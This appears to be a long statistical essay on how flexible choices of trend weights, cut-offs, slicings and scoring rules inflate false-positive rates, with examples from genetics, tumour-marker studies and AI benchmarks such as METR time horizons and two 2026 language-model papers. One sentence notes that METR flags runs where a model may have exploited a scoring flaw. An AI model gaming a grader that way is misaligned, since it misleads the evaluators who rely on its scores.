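Talluri, Wang and Shete (2014), in *Calculation of exact p-values when SNPs are tested using multiple genetic models*, measured the false-positive rate by simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 people who had a disease, 1,000 who did not, and a genetic variant that had no effect on the disease. They then tested each data set with the three weightings at the 5% level.

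| Method | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) only | 4.4% |
| (0, 1, 1) only | 4.5% |
| (0, 0, 1) only | 5.6% |
| Smallest of the three p-values | 10.5% |
| Bonferroni correction | 3.0% |
| Exact joint p-value | 4.7% |

The variant had a frequency of 40%, which would normally mean that 36% of people carry no copies, 48% carry one and 16% carry two. For groups in those proportions, the joint normal calculation gives a false-positive rate of 10.4%. The observed 10.5% agrees well with this, because a rate near 10% estimated from 1,000 data sets has a standard error of about one percentage point.

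The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the three tests needed a p-value of 0.0167 or lower. This keeps the false-positive rate below 5% however the tests are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap as much as these do. The exact method calculates probabilities from the joint distribution of the three statistics and keeps the rate close to 5%. Talluri and colleagues developed it partly because that distribution is discrete and can have many peaks, which makes the normal approximation less reliable in small samples.

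A stricter significance level makes false positives much rarer but does not remove the problem. If the evaluator in the running example claims a trend only when the smallest of the three nominal p-values is below 0.01, the false-positive rate is 2.1%, about twice the 1% the evaluator would report.

#### Why analysts try several weightings

Talluri and colleagues also simulated variants that do affect the disease, and their results show how much power an analyst can lose by choosing the wrong weights in advance. The table gives the power of each method at a variant frequency of 40%. The researchers left out the method that takes the smallest of the three p-values because its false-positive rate was too high for a fair comparison.

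| Method | Steady climb | Early jump | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) only | 82% | 66% | 41% |
| (0, 1, 1) only | 68% | 80% | 12% |
| (0, 0, 1) only | 59% | 16% | 59% |
| Bonferroni correction | 72% | 67% | 45% |
| Exact joint p-value | 74% | 73% | 52% |

An analyst who commits to (0, 1, 1) has an 80% chance of detecting an early jump but only a 12% chance of detecting a late one. Committing to (0, 0, 1) is nearly as bad for detecting an early jump. Equal spacing is the safest single choice in this table, but its lowest chance of detection is 41%, well below the 59% that the right weights would have achieved.

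Choosing a single weighting is riskier for late jumps when the variant is rarer, because few people carry two copies. At a frequency of 20%, the power to detect a late jump was 25% with (0, 0, 1), 12% with (0, 1, 2) and 6% with (0, 1, 1). The last figure is barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate. An evaluator would face a similar problem with a benchmark that has only a few very hard tasks.

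Analysts therefore have a good reason to try more than one weighting. The bottom two rows show that they can do so and still control the false-positive rate, though with less power than a correct guess would give. In each column, the exact method had between 7 and 8 percentage points less power than the best single weighting, a much smaller loss than a wrong guess can cause.

### The best monotone weighting

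An evaluator who sets the weights to match a plot can choose any middle weight between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 or 0.625, rather than one of three options. With more groups, there are more weights to adjust. To find the false-positive rate of such a search, we need the distribution of the largest z over all monotone weights.

Bartholomew supplied it in 1959. Consiglio, Shan and Wilding (2014), in *A Comparison of Exact Tests for Trend with Binary Endpoints*, describe how his statistic works for success rates. The analyst first fits a set of rates that never fall from one group to the next. If the observed rates already satisfy this condition, they are the fitted rates. If two neighbouring groups are out of order, the analyst merges them and gives both their combined rate, and repeats this until no rate falls. The statistic then measures how far the fitted rates p̂ᵢ lie from the overall rate r:

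B = Σ nᵢ (p̂ᵢ − r)² / (r(1 − r))

The counts in the previous section were 9, 24 and 27, with success rates of 30%, 60% and 54%. The last two rates are out of order, so medium and high effort are merged into one group with 51 successes in 90 tasks, or 56.7%. The fitted rates are then 30%, 56.7% and 56.7%, and B = 6.4. The trend test with weights (0, 1, 1) gives z = 2.53 on the same counts, and 2.53² is also 6.4.

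B always equals the largest z² that monotone weights can produce for a rising trend, and the fitted rates are the weights that produce it. (If the fitted rates are all equal, B is zero.) *Bartholomew's tests for ordered alternatives*, a page of statistical tables, defines a version of the statistic for group averages directly as a maximum over all ordered sets of weights.

Consiglio and colleagues give a larger example, in which four groups of ten subjects receive doses of 0, 2.5, 25 and 250 units, and 0, 1, 4 and 3 of them respond. The trend test gives p = 0.26 with the doses as weights and p = 0.033 with their logarithms (after adding 0.01 to each dose to avoid taking the logarithm of zero). Both scales are defensible. The monotone weights that best fit the results, equivalent to (0, 0.29, 1, 1), give a still smaller nominal two-sided p-value of 0.015 (z² = 5.94).

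#### The null distribution

For one fixed weighting, z² follows a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom. B follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions, for a reason that Agresti and Coull (1996), in *Order-Restricted Tests for Stratified Comparisons of Binomial Proportions*, explain. Merging may leave anywhere from one to k distinct fitted rates. If it leaves a of them, the merged table has a groups, and B behaves like a chi-squared statistic with a − 1 degrees of freedom. The overall probability of exceeding a cut-off c is therefore

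P(B > c) = Σ pₐ P(χ² with a − 1 degrees of freedom > c)

where pₐ is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of ending up with a distinct rates. The term for a = 1 contributes nothing, because B is then zero.

With three equal groups, p₃ is 1/6, because the observed rates are equally likely to fall in any of six orders and only one of those orders rises throughout. The other values are p₂ = 1/2 and p₁ = 1/3. For k equal groups, pₐ is an unsigned Stirling number of the first kind (the number of ways to arrange k items into a cycles) divided by k!. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2017) uses this result for a related test.

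A one-sided test with fixed weights is significant at the 5% level when z exceeds 1.645, which means that z² exceeds 2.706. A chi-squared variable exceeds 2.706 with probability 0.100 if it has 1 degree of freedom and 0.259 if it has 2. For three equal groups, the false-positive rate of the search is

1/2 × 0.100 + 1/6 × 0.259 = 0.093

or 9.3%. With five equal groups, the mixture includes distributions with up to 4 degrees of freedom, and the rate is 15.9%.

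The evaluator needs a higher cut-off to bring the rate back to 5%. Consiglio and colleagues use Bartholomew's values of 3.820 for three equal groups and 4.528 for four, compared with 2.706 for a single fixed weighting. In terms of z, the cut-off rises from 1.64 to 1.95 for three groups and 2.13 for four. The dose example, with z² = 5.94, is still significant at either of these higher cut-offs.

The value for three groups is almost the same as 1.96, the two-sided cut-off for one fixed weighting. An evaluator who expected a rise, searched all monotone weights and then applied the two-sided cut-off would therefore have a false-positive rate very close to 5%. The rate is higher if the evaluator would also have reported a fall. In the running example, searching all monotone weights in both directions gives a rate of 9.9%. Taking the best of just the steady climb and the two jumps gives 9.7%, so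 with three groups these three weightings account for most of the increase.

Unequal group sizes change the probabilities in the mixture. For three groups, p₂ stays at 1/2, and p₃ is the angle whose cosine is ρ, divided by 360 degrees. Here ρ is the correlation between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). In the running example the angle is 60.8 degrees, so p₃ is 0.169 and the one-sided rate is 9.4%, compared with 9.3% for equal groups. With more than three groups there is usually no simple formula, and *Wald type and Phi-divergence based test-statistics for isotonic binomial proportions* (2014) estimates the probabilities by simulation.

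Small groups are a bigger concern. Consiglio and colleagues calculated exact false-positive rates for three or four groups of 10 or 20 subjects each. With Bartholomew's cut-offs, the rate exceeded 5% for some true success rates in three of the four settings. With the ordinary trend test and equally spaced weights, this happened in all four. Evaluators with small difficulty tiers should therefore not rely on the normal approximation, even when they have fixed the weights.

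### The best of all possible weights

Some explanations of a result call for weights that are not monotone. For example, an evaluator might say that reasoning helps up to a point and then hurts, which suits weights such as (0, 1, 0.5). If every such pattern would have counted as a finding, the search is unrestricted, and the largest possible z² is the general (Pearson) chi-squared statistic.

The proof takes a few lines. Write pᵢ = xᵢ/nᵢ for the observed success rate in group i. The surplus in group i is nᵢ(pᵢ − r), and subtracting the average weight from every weight leaves T unchanged:

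T = Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(pᵢ − r)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Applied to T, it gives

T² ≤ Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ nᵢ (pᵢ − r)²

Dividing both sides by Var(T) = r(1 − r) Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)² removes the weights from the right-hand side:

z² ≤ Σ nᵢ (pᵢ − r)² / (r(1 − r)) = X²

The right-hand side is Pearson's chi-squared, X². The two sides are equal exactly when the weights have the same relative spacing as the observed success rates, in the same or reverse order. The best weights are therefore the success rates themselves. *Robust Tests in Genome-Wide Scans under Incomplete Linkage Disequilibrium* (Zheng, Joo and colleagues, 2009) likewise describes Pearson's test for three groups as identical to a trend test that takes its weights from the data.

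For any weighting, z² equals X² times the squared correlation between the weights and the success rates, with each group again counted once per task. In the running example, X² is 5.33. The weights (0, 1, 2) have a correlation of 0.99 with the success rates, so z² is 5.22, or 98% of X². The weights (0, 0, 1) have a correlation of 0.80, so z² is 3.43, or 64% of X².

Under the null hypothesis, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. An evaluator who fits the weights to the results and then uses 3.841, the two-sided cut-off for one fixed weighting, is comparing X² with a cut-off meant for 1 degree of freedom. The table shows the resulting false-positive rates, alongside those for the one-sided monotone search. The monotone figures are for equal groups, while the figures for unrestricted weights hold for any group sizes.

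| Groups | Best monotone weights, one-sided | Best of any weights, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 15.9% | 42.8% |
| 10 | 26.0% | 92.2% |

Requiring the weights to be monotone considerably limits the rise in the false-positive rate, because most chance patterns across ten groups go up and down several times and no monotone weighting can match them closely. Without that requirement, an evaluator with ten difficulty tiers is almost certain to find some weighting that gives a nominally significant result.

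The correct cut-offs for an unrestricted search are the ordinary chi-squared values, which Purdue University's *Critical Values for Chi-Square Distribution* lists as 5.991 for three groups, 9.488 for five and 16.919 for ten. The corresponding z cut-offs are 2.45, 3.08 and 4.11.

These cut-offs show why a test that ignores the order of the groups is less likely to detect a real trend. Agresti and Coull point out that when the true rates rise at every step and the samples are large, the observed rates will usually rise too. Bartholomew's statistic then equals the one that ignores order, but its cut-off is lower (3.820 instead of 5.991 for three groups of equal size). In their example, a drug trial with three doses at 13 centres, the estimated p-value was 0.07 for a test that used the order of the doses and 0.15 for the corresponding test that ignored it.

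Because X² is the upper limit on z², a small X² also rules out a strong trend under every weighting. Suppose a benchmark has eight difficulty tiers and the general chi-squared statistic is 4.0 on 7 degrees of freedom. No choice of weights could then give a z² above 4.0, and to reach even 3.84, the weights would need a correlation of about 0.98 with the observed rates.

An evaluator who chose the weights to match those rates exactly could still report a trend significant at the 5% level (z² = 4.0, p = 0.046). The general test would give p = 0.78 on the same data. With eight groups and no real differences between them, a trend test with weights fitted to the results gives p < 0.05 about 80% of the time.

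## Slices, thresholds and scoring rules as choices of weights

Evaluators often set the weights of a trend test without realizing it. They do so when they decide where easy tasks end and hard ones begin, whether to report two small slices as one, or whether to measure task length in minutes or on a logarithmic scale. Other decisions, such as changing the grader, look similar but alter the data that the weights apply to.

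An evaluator can tell whether a decision is a choice of weights by starting from the finest table available, with nᵢ tasks and xᵢ successes in each slice. If the decision changes only the numbers tᵢ, it is a choice of weights, and the table's general chi-squared statistic is still an upper bound on z². If it changes any nᵢ or xᵢ, it creates a new table with its own bound.

| Decision | Effect on the trend test | Same table? |
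|---|---|---|
| Split the tiers into "easy" and "hard" | Weights of 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Merge neighbouring slices | Equal weights for those slices | Yes |
| Use log minutes instead of minutes | Different spacing | Yes |
| Move a slice boundary | Some tasks change groups | No |
| Drop items | nᵢ falls, and xᵢ may fall | No |
| Change the grader, the pass mark or the number of attempts | xᵢ changes | No |

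### Splitting and merging

Suppose a benchmark has five difficulty tiers. Calling the first three easy and the last two hard gives the weights (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and the trend test becomes an ordinary comparison of two success rates. The threshold can go in four places, so there are four such weightings.

Merging slices gives them the same weight. z is the same whether the evaluator adds their counts together or keeps them separate with equal weights, because the surpluses add and the variance depends only on how many tasks carry each weight. If the evaluator merges tiers 2 and 3 and numbers the resulting slices from 1 to 4, the weights are (1, 2, 2, 3, 4). This also puts tier 1 closer to tiers 4 and 5 than equal spacing does.

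Merging slices does change the general chi-squared test, which loses a degree of freedom and can have a smaller statistic. An evaluator who uses that statistic as a limit on z² should therefore compute it from the unmerged slices.

Coarse splits also lose information. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) reports that splitting a measurement at its median reduces power as much as discarding a third of the data. With four or five groups, the loss can be small.

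### Minutes or log minutes

The dose example from Consiglio and colleagues shows how much spacing alone can matter. It has 0, 1, 4 and 3 responders out of ten at doses of 0, 2.5, 25 and 250 units. The table adds three weightings to the dose and log-dose ones and rescales all five to run from 0 to 1.

| Weights based on | Rescaled weights | z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | (0, 0.01, 0.10, 1) | 1.12 | 0.2615 |
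| log(dose + 0.01) | (0, 0.55, 0.77, 1) | 2.13 | 0.0332 |
| log(dose + 1) | (0, 0.23, 0.59, 1) | 2.04 | 0.042 |
| Equal spacing | (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1) | 2.12 | 0.034 |
| Any dose or none | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 1.83 | 0.068 |

With the raw doses as weights, the highest dose is so far from the others that the test does little more than compare it with the rest. The response rate at that dose was 30%, below the 40% at 25 units, so the test gives little evidence of a trend. Using the logarithms of the doses spreads out the lower ones and gives the rise from 0% to 40% more influence.

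The analyst also chooses the constant added before taking logarithms. As it shrinks towards zero, the zero-dose group moves further from the others and the weights approach (0, 1, 1, 1), which give p = 0.068. As it grows, the weights approach the raw doses, which give p = 0.26. An analyst who chose "log dose" in advance could still move the result across the 5% level by changing the constant.

Task lengths are never zero, so they need no constant, but they raise the same question of spacing. The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In March 2026, METR (2026) gave the probability of success on a task of length t as

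p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

where h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A trend test that uses log t as the weights tests whether β is zero.

METR uses the curve to estimate h and does not need to test whether longer tasks are harder. An evaluator with a small benchmark might need the test, and the result could depend on whether task length is measured in minutes or log minutes. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks that take a person about 3 minutes, 40 that take 30 minutes and 40 that take 5 hours, and solves 31, 21 and 20 of them. The decline is significant with log minutes, which give weights of (0, 0.5, 1) (z = −2.51, p = 0.012), but not with minutes, which give weights of (0, 0.09, 1) (z = −1.76, p = 0.078).

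The logarithmic scale is a sensible default for task lengths that range from seconds to days, but it fits some ranges better than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to linear in log time over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. For the three slices above, this curve would put the middle weight well below 0.5, perhaps closer to the weight from minutes than to the weight from log minutes. The log scale would fit better for slices at 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours. An evaluator could use a curve like this to fix the weights for a new model before testing it.

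The longest tasks are an added problem because their lengths are often uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. When researchers have no human times and estimate the length instead, 80% of their estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. As a check, METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which amounts to giving them all the same weight. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

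METR's November 2026 update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), makes the top of the scale even more important. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

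A slice labelled "over 4 hours" has no natural midpoint, so its weight is partly a guess. Aktas and Wu (2015), in *Marginal Homogeneity Model for Ordered Categories with Open Ends*, study this problem in a different test, which compares two distributions over the same ordered categories. Two sets of weights gave z = 1.17 and z = 3.93 on one simulated table with open-ended categories.

If every task length is too short by the same factor, each log weight is off by the same constant, so the trend test's z does not change. The time horizon does change by that factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a similar contrast after revising the human times to account for failed attempts. Horizons rose by 28–47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

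### Searching for a cut-off

An evaluator with no particular threshold in mind may try every threshold and report the one that best separates successes from failures. The result is a maximally selected chi-squared statistic, the largest of the chi-squared values from all possible two-way splits. Miller and Siegmund showed in 1982 that the usual chi-squared cut-offs are wrong for this statistic, and tabulated correct ones for large samples.

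Cancer researchers did the same with tumour markers for years, calling the threshold with the smallest p-value the "optimal" cut-point. Altman and three colleagues warned in 1994 that this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to around 40%, and that a smallest p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a genuine one of 0.05. Altman repeated the warning in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (1998), where he identified three studies in recent issues of a single journal that had used, or probably used, the method. One reported p-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers, which became 0.29 and 0.06 after correction.

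Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrate the problem with real data from breast cancer patients. They had measured the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA, and they randomly reassigned these values among the patients so that any link with survival could only be due to chance. In 100 such shuffles, the best cut-point was significant 44 times. They then applied a correction based on the distribution of the maximum:

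p_corrected = φ(z)(z − 1/z) ln[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z

Here φ is the standard normal density, z is the value corresponding to the smallest two-sided p-value, and ε is the proportion of patients at each end of the range where the researchers do not allow a cut-point. With the correction, 5 of the 100 shuffles were significant. In the original data, the best cut-point had p = 0.007, which the correction raised to 0.123.

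These rates are so high because the marker varied almost continuously and offered dozens of possible cut-points. A benchmark with a few tiers offers far fewer. Boulesteix (2005), in *Maximally selected chi-square statistics for at least ordinal scaled variables*, derives the statistic's exact distribution for K ordered categories, which have only K − 1 possible cut-points. Holländer and colleagues mention an improved Bonferroni inequality, which subtracts the overlap between neighbouring cut-points and can give a rough figure. Using it with two-sided tests at the 5% level, I get a false-positive rate of at most about 16% for five equal tiers and 29% for ten. But an evaluator who searches for a threshold in the individual task lengths is much closer to the tumour-marker case.

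Boulesteix's simulations also suggest a risk in comparing slicings of different fineness. Three variables with 3, 7 and 10 categories were unrelated to the outcome, so a fair method should have ranked each first about a third of the time. In one setting, a method designed for continuous data ranked them first 14%, 37% and 50% of the time respectively. An evaluator who tries several slicings and keeps the one with the best cut-off will tend to favour the finest for a similar reason, because it has the most cut-offs to choose from.

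The search covers more splits if the evaluator would also report that a model does unusually well or badly in the middle of the range. *Maximally selected Chi-squared statistics and non-monotonic associations* (Boulesteix and Strobl, 2007) considers two cut-points that separate an interval from everything else, which is equivalent to using weights such as (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Six tiers allow 5 splits with one cut-point, but 15 with one or two cut-points.

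Searching for a threshold at which an intervention starts to work has the same problem. *A Simulation Study Comparing Different Statistical Approaches* found a false-positive rate of about 50% when researchers chose the biomarker cut-off that made a treatment's effect differ most between patients above and below it. The equivalent in an AI evaluation would be choosing the task length above which a new tool seems to help most.

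None of this is an objection to a threshold chosen beforehand. Altman and Royston consider recognised cut-points, round numbers, cut-points from earlier studies and even the sample median preferable to picking the most convincing split, a strategy they say "should never be used".

### Choices that change the table

Dropping a few tasks can raise z² more than any reweighting. In the running example, the general chi-squared statistic is 5.33, so no weights can raise z² above that. Suppose the evaluator decides, after seeing the results, that 3 of the 120 tasks were too ambiguous to count, all of them low-effort tasks the model solved. The low-effort result changes from 10 of 30 to 7 of 27. With the weights still at (0, 1, 2), z² rises from 5.22 to 7.68, above the original limit, and p falls from 0.022 to 0.006.

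Removing ambiguous tasks is good practice if the evaluator judges their ambiguity without knowing whether the model succeeded. Even a neutral rule can have a large effect when few tasks are informative. METR recalculated its horizons using only private tasks, leaving out about 15% of the suite. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the removal of a handful of long research tasks on which the model had done very well. Suites also change for ordinary reasons. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the new horizons mostly stayed within the earlier confidence intervals, but the growth trend changed slightly.

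Moving a slice boundary also changes the table, because tasks near the boundary switch groups. We can still describe this as a choice of weights if we treat every task as its own slice, but the general chi-squared statistic then always equals the number of tasks. In the running example, the limit on z² would be 120, which is too high to rule out any result.

**Number of attempts.** A scoring rule determines which tasks count as solved, so it can change a trend's shape as well as its size. Suppose the success rates of 33%, 50% and 60% apply to every attempt at every task in a group, and attempts are independent. If one success in three attempts is enough, the rates become 70%, 88% and 94%, an early jump followed by a plateau. If all three attempts must succeed, they become 4%, 13% and 22%, a steady climb. An evaluator who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can therefore change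 which weights fit best.

**Graders.** METR flags runs in which a model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. METR also reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. If a stricter grader rejects work mostly on long tasks, which are harder to finish cleanly, it will create or steepen a decline with task length. That decline may be real, but it is in a different measure of success.

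**Partial credit.** When tasks earn fractions of a point, the results are no longer just successes and failures, and the factor r(1 − r) overstates the variance of a single result. Using it anyway makes z too small, so analysts usually estimate the variance from the grades instead.

A pass mark is a threshold that turns grades back into successes and failures by giving every grade below it an outcome weight of 0 and every grade above it a weight of 1. Choosing a pass mark is like choosing the outcome weights in the trial of trauma patients, where the outcomes ranged from death to good recovery. The chi-squared limit for a pass-or-fail table assumes a fixed pass mark, so it does not cover a search over pass marks.

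### Thirty-six analyses

The number of possible analyses multiplies with each choice. Suppose an evaluator can divide a benchmark into four tiers in 3 ways, split each set of tiers into easy and hard at 3 thresholds, and use any of 4 scoring rules. There are then 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 analyses, and a report could present any of them as a single comparison.

If each is a two-sided test at the 5% level and no trend exists under any of the slicings or scoring rules, the chance of at least one significant result is at most

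1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84

or 84%. This would be the exact rate if the 36 tests were independent. It is also an upper limit for correlated tests, provided the z-values are jointly normal, by a result known as Šidák's inequality. Without joint normality, the only general limit is the sum of the 36 individual rates, which is 180% and therefore no limit at all.

The true rate should be well below 84% because the analyses, like the three weightings in the running example, share most of their data. Correlation between the tests doesn't change the average number of significant results in an evaluation with no real trend, which is 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, but it concentrates those results in fewer evaluations. The rate would be about 55% if every pair of z-values had a correlation of 0.5, and about 27% if the correlation were 0.8.

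The 36 analyses use only 12 tables, one for each combination of slicing and scoring rule, because the three thresholds are weightings of the same table. With equal tiers, allowing for the overlap among the thresholds lowers the limit only from 84% to about 80%. The more the slicings and scoring rules agree, the further the true rate falls below that. Choosing between two graders who disagree on one task in fifty raises the rate very little, but choosing between one attempt and five could raise it a good deal.

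### Trend weights and item weights

A leaderboard's item weights determine how much each task counts towards a model's overall result, while trend weights set the spacing between groups when their success rates are compared. If a model's success rate rises by ten percentage points in every group, any item-weighted average also rises by ten points, but the trend, measured as a difference between the groups, stays the same.

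Adding a constant to every trend weight does not change the result of a trend test, so weights of (0, 1) and (10, 11) are equivalent there. Adding a constant to every item weight, however, can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, model B solves 60% and 35%, and there are equally many of each. With item weights of 0 for easy tasks and 1 for hard ones, B leads by 35% to 20%. Adding 10 to both weights puts A ahead by 49% to 47%.

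Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, give an example with 30 language models and 35,550 questions. Their method gives more credit for correct answers to difficult questions. It ranks Qwen2-0.5B above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, even though Qwen2-0.5B answered fewer questions correctly overall (20.2% against 30.49%), because it did better on the hard ones (5.5% against 2.4%). An evaluator who chose between plain and weighted averages after seeing the results could put either model ahead, but the false-positive rates for trend weights do not apply to that choice.

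One analysis can use both kinds of weight. METR's curve places each task by the logarithm of its length, which acts as a trend weight. METR also groups similar tasks into families and gives each task an item weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks. With item weights like these, the simple variance formula for T no longer applies, and METR instead estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling families, tasks and attempts.

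Item weights derived from results need particular care if an evaluator also uses them to define difficulty tiers. Zhang and colleagues count a question as difficult if capable models fail it, so each model's own failures affect which questions count as hard. Suppose there were only two models, both guessing at random with a 50% chance of success, and the tiers were the questions that neither, one or both of them failed. Each model's success rates across the tiers would be 100%, about 50% and 0%, a perfect trend created entirely by the tier definitions. The effect is much weaker with 30 models, and Zhang and colleagues found that removing any single model left the difficulty ranking almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998). An evaluator can avoid the effect altogether by leaving out the tested model when defining the tiers.

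## Trend tests and selective reporting in published AI evaluations

Two 2026 papers that apply the Cochran–Armitage test to language models report enough detail to repeat the test with other weights. A change of weights reverses the direction of the result in one paper, but no monotone weights can do so in the other. Neither paper gives any sign that its authors chose weights to suit their results. The evidence on selective analysis comes from other studies, most of them experiments on AI systems that analyse data.

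### Markdown failures at four levels of nesting

*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tests whether language models can keep track of nested blocks in Markdown, a plain-text formatting language. A code block in Markdown starts and ends with a "fence", usually three backticks. If a model wraps its whole answer in one fenced block and uses fences of the same length inside it, a program that reads the answer can end the outer block too early. Lee and Kang call this a latent collision when the opening and closing fences still balance.

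Their prompts have four levels of nesting:

1. The document contains one code example.
2. It also shows the raw Markdown source of that example.
3. It shows raw source in at least two places.
4. It contains code examples, a table, a quotation and a numbered list, but no raw source.

Nine models each answered 2,160 prompts. When the levels are treated as equally spaced, the pooled rate of latent collisions has a significant upward trend (z = 6.17), and so do the rates for five of the models. Four of those five trends remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests.

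OpenAI's GPT-4o is one of the four models without a significant trend. Its collision rates were 63.5%, 33.5%, 35.6% and 67.0%, which correspond to 343, 181, 192 and 362 out of 540 answers per level. The table shows the trend test results for the same counts under other weightings.

| Weights | What they compare | z | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2, 3) | Steady climb | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | Last two levels (51.3%) with first two (48.5%) | 1.29 | 0.20 |
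| (0, 0, 0, 1) | Last level (67.0%) with the rest (44.2%) | 9.19 | < 0.001 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | Last three levels (45.4%) with the first (63.5%) | −7.30 | < 0.001 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | Outer levels (65.3%) with inner ones (34.5%) | 14.29 | < 0.001 |

A cut before the last level gives a very strong rise (z = 9.2), and a cut after the first gives a very strong fall (z = −7.3). These are the extremes over all monotone weights, so an analyst could obtain any z between them without using weights that look strange.

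Neither trend describes the data, because the rates are U-shaped. The general chi-squared statistic is 205.9. Equal spacing accounts for less than 1% of it, and the U-shaped weights (1, 0, 0, 1) account for 99%. The equal-spacing result therefore does not show that nesting makes no difference to GPT-4o. Lee and Kang point out the U shape for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

Lee and Kang gave each prompt in three versions, which required the model to wrap its whole answer in a fenced block, forbade it, or left the choice to the model. In the open version, GPT-4o's overall rate of boundary failures was 83.3%, 2.2%, 10.6% and 93.3% across the four levels. The model probably wrapped most of its answers at the first and last levels and stopped when the prompt asked for raw source, which is a plausible cause of the shape. When the prompt required wrapping, the failure rate was above 93% at every level.

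The order of the levels is open to doubt because "nesting" has two defensible readings, which lead to opposite conclusions. The fourth level has requests for more kinds of formatting than the third, but none for raw source. An analyst who took "nesting" to mean the number of raw-source examples requested would use the weights (0, 1, 2, 0), which give z = −12.6 for GPT-4o.

The pooled result depends on the weights in the same way. The pooled rates are 39.6%, 24.1%, 32.5% and 43.3%. I get a z of about 14 when I compare the last level with the first three, and about −8 when I compare the first level with the last three. A single model can also have a significant upward trend when its rates are U-shaped. Qwen3-7B has z = 3.20, although its rate was slightly lower at the fourth level (52.6%) than at the first (53.7%). Its trend comes from the rise between the second level (13.2%) and the third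 (47.0%). The rate doesn't rise at every step in any of the nine models.

The result also depends on which outcome is tested. A model that avoids latent collisions may fail in another way, such as leaving a block open, so Lee and Kang caution against reading one of the low collision rates as robustness. If we count every kind of boundary failure, the pooled rates are 52.3%, 59.9%, 58.9% and 52.0%. These rates form an inverted U instead of the earlier U, and equal spacing gives a z of about −0.5.

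Lee and Kang built the prompts from 180 combinations of a task and a programming or markup language, and used each combination at every level in all three versions of the prompt. This reuse usually makes the ordinary test's p-value too large. If we compare the levels separately within each version and then combine the comparisons, GPT-4o's z for equal spacing rises from 1.31 to about 1.9 (p of about 0.055). Matching the answers by task as well could change z again, but that requires the individual results.

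Nothing in the paper suggests that Lee and Kang tried other weights, and they report the rates for every model, including those without a significant trend. But a reader can't check when they chose the weights, because their table of planned tests lists the trend test only for the length of the outer fence. They later tested seven newer models, and only Claude Sonnet 5 had a significant trend across the four levels (z = 2.87).

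### False alarms over five model generations

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) studies what happens when several AI agents review a long document together, each reading only some of its sections. Fukui planted contradictions between distant sections and measured how often they appeared in the combined report. To measure false alarms, Fukui also ran the reviews on versions without the contradictions.

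The trend test covers five successive configurations of Anthropic's models, with 24 clean-document runs each. In order, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 6 runs had at least one false alarm, which gives z = 2.54 and p = 0.011. Fukui also scored each run separately for four possible contradictions, which makes 96 observations per configuration. Scored this way, there were 1, 1, 4, 6 and 9 false alarms, and the trend is stronger (z = 3.31, p = 0.0009).

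The four observations from one run may not be independent, because they all come from one report on one document. A model may be more prone to false alarms in some runs than in others, and so raise several at once. If the 21 false alarms had occurred independently at each generation's rate, we would expect them to fall in about 19 different runs. They fell in 15, which may be a sign of this clustering.

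Fukui reports both levels, so the reader can see which conclusions depend on the unit of analysis. The upward trend is significant at both levels, but the direct comparison of the first generation with the last is significant per error (p = 0.018) and not per run (p = 0.097). Fukui explains the difference by saying that the run-level count discards information. That is true, but the error-level test may also overstate the information if observations in the same run are correlated. If that correlation is ρ, the variance of T grows by a factor of 1 + 3ρ, and the error-level trend stays significant at the 5% level unless ρ exceeds about 0.62.

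Run-level analysis doesn't remove all dependence, because the 24 runs in each generation use only four documents. The result is stronger evidence about those four documents than about documents in general.

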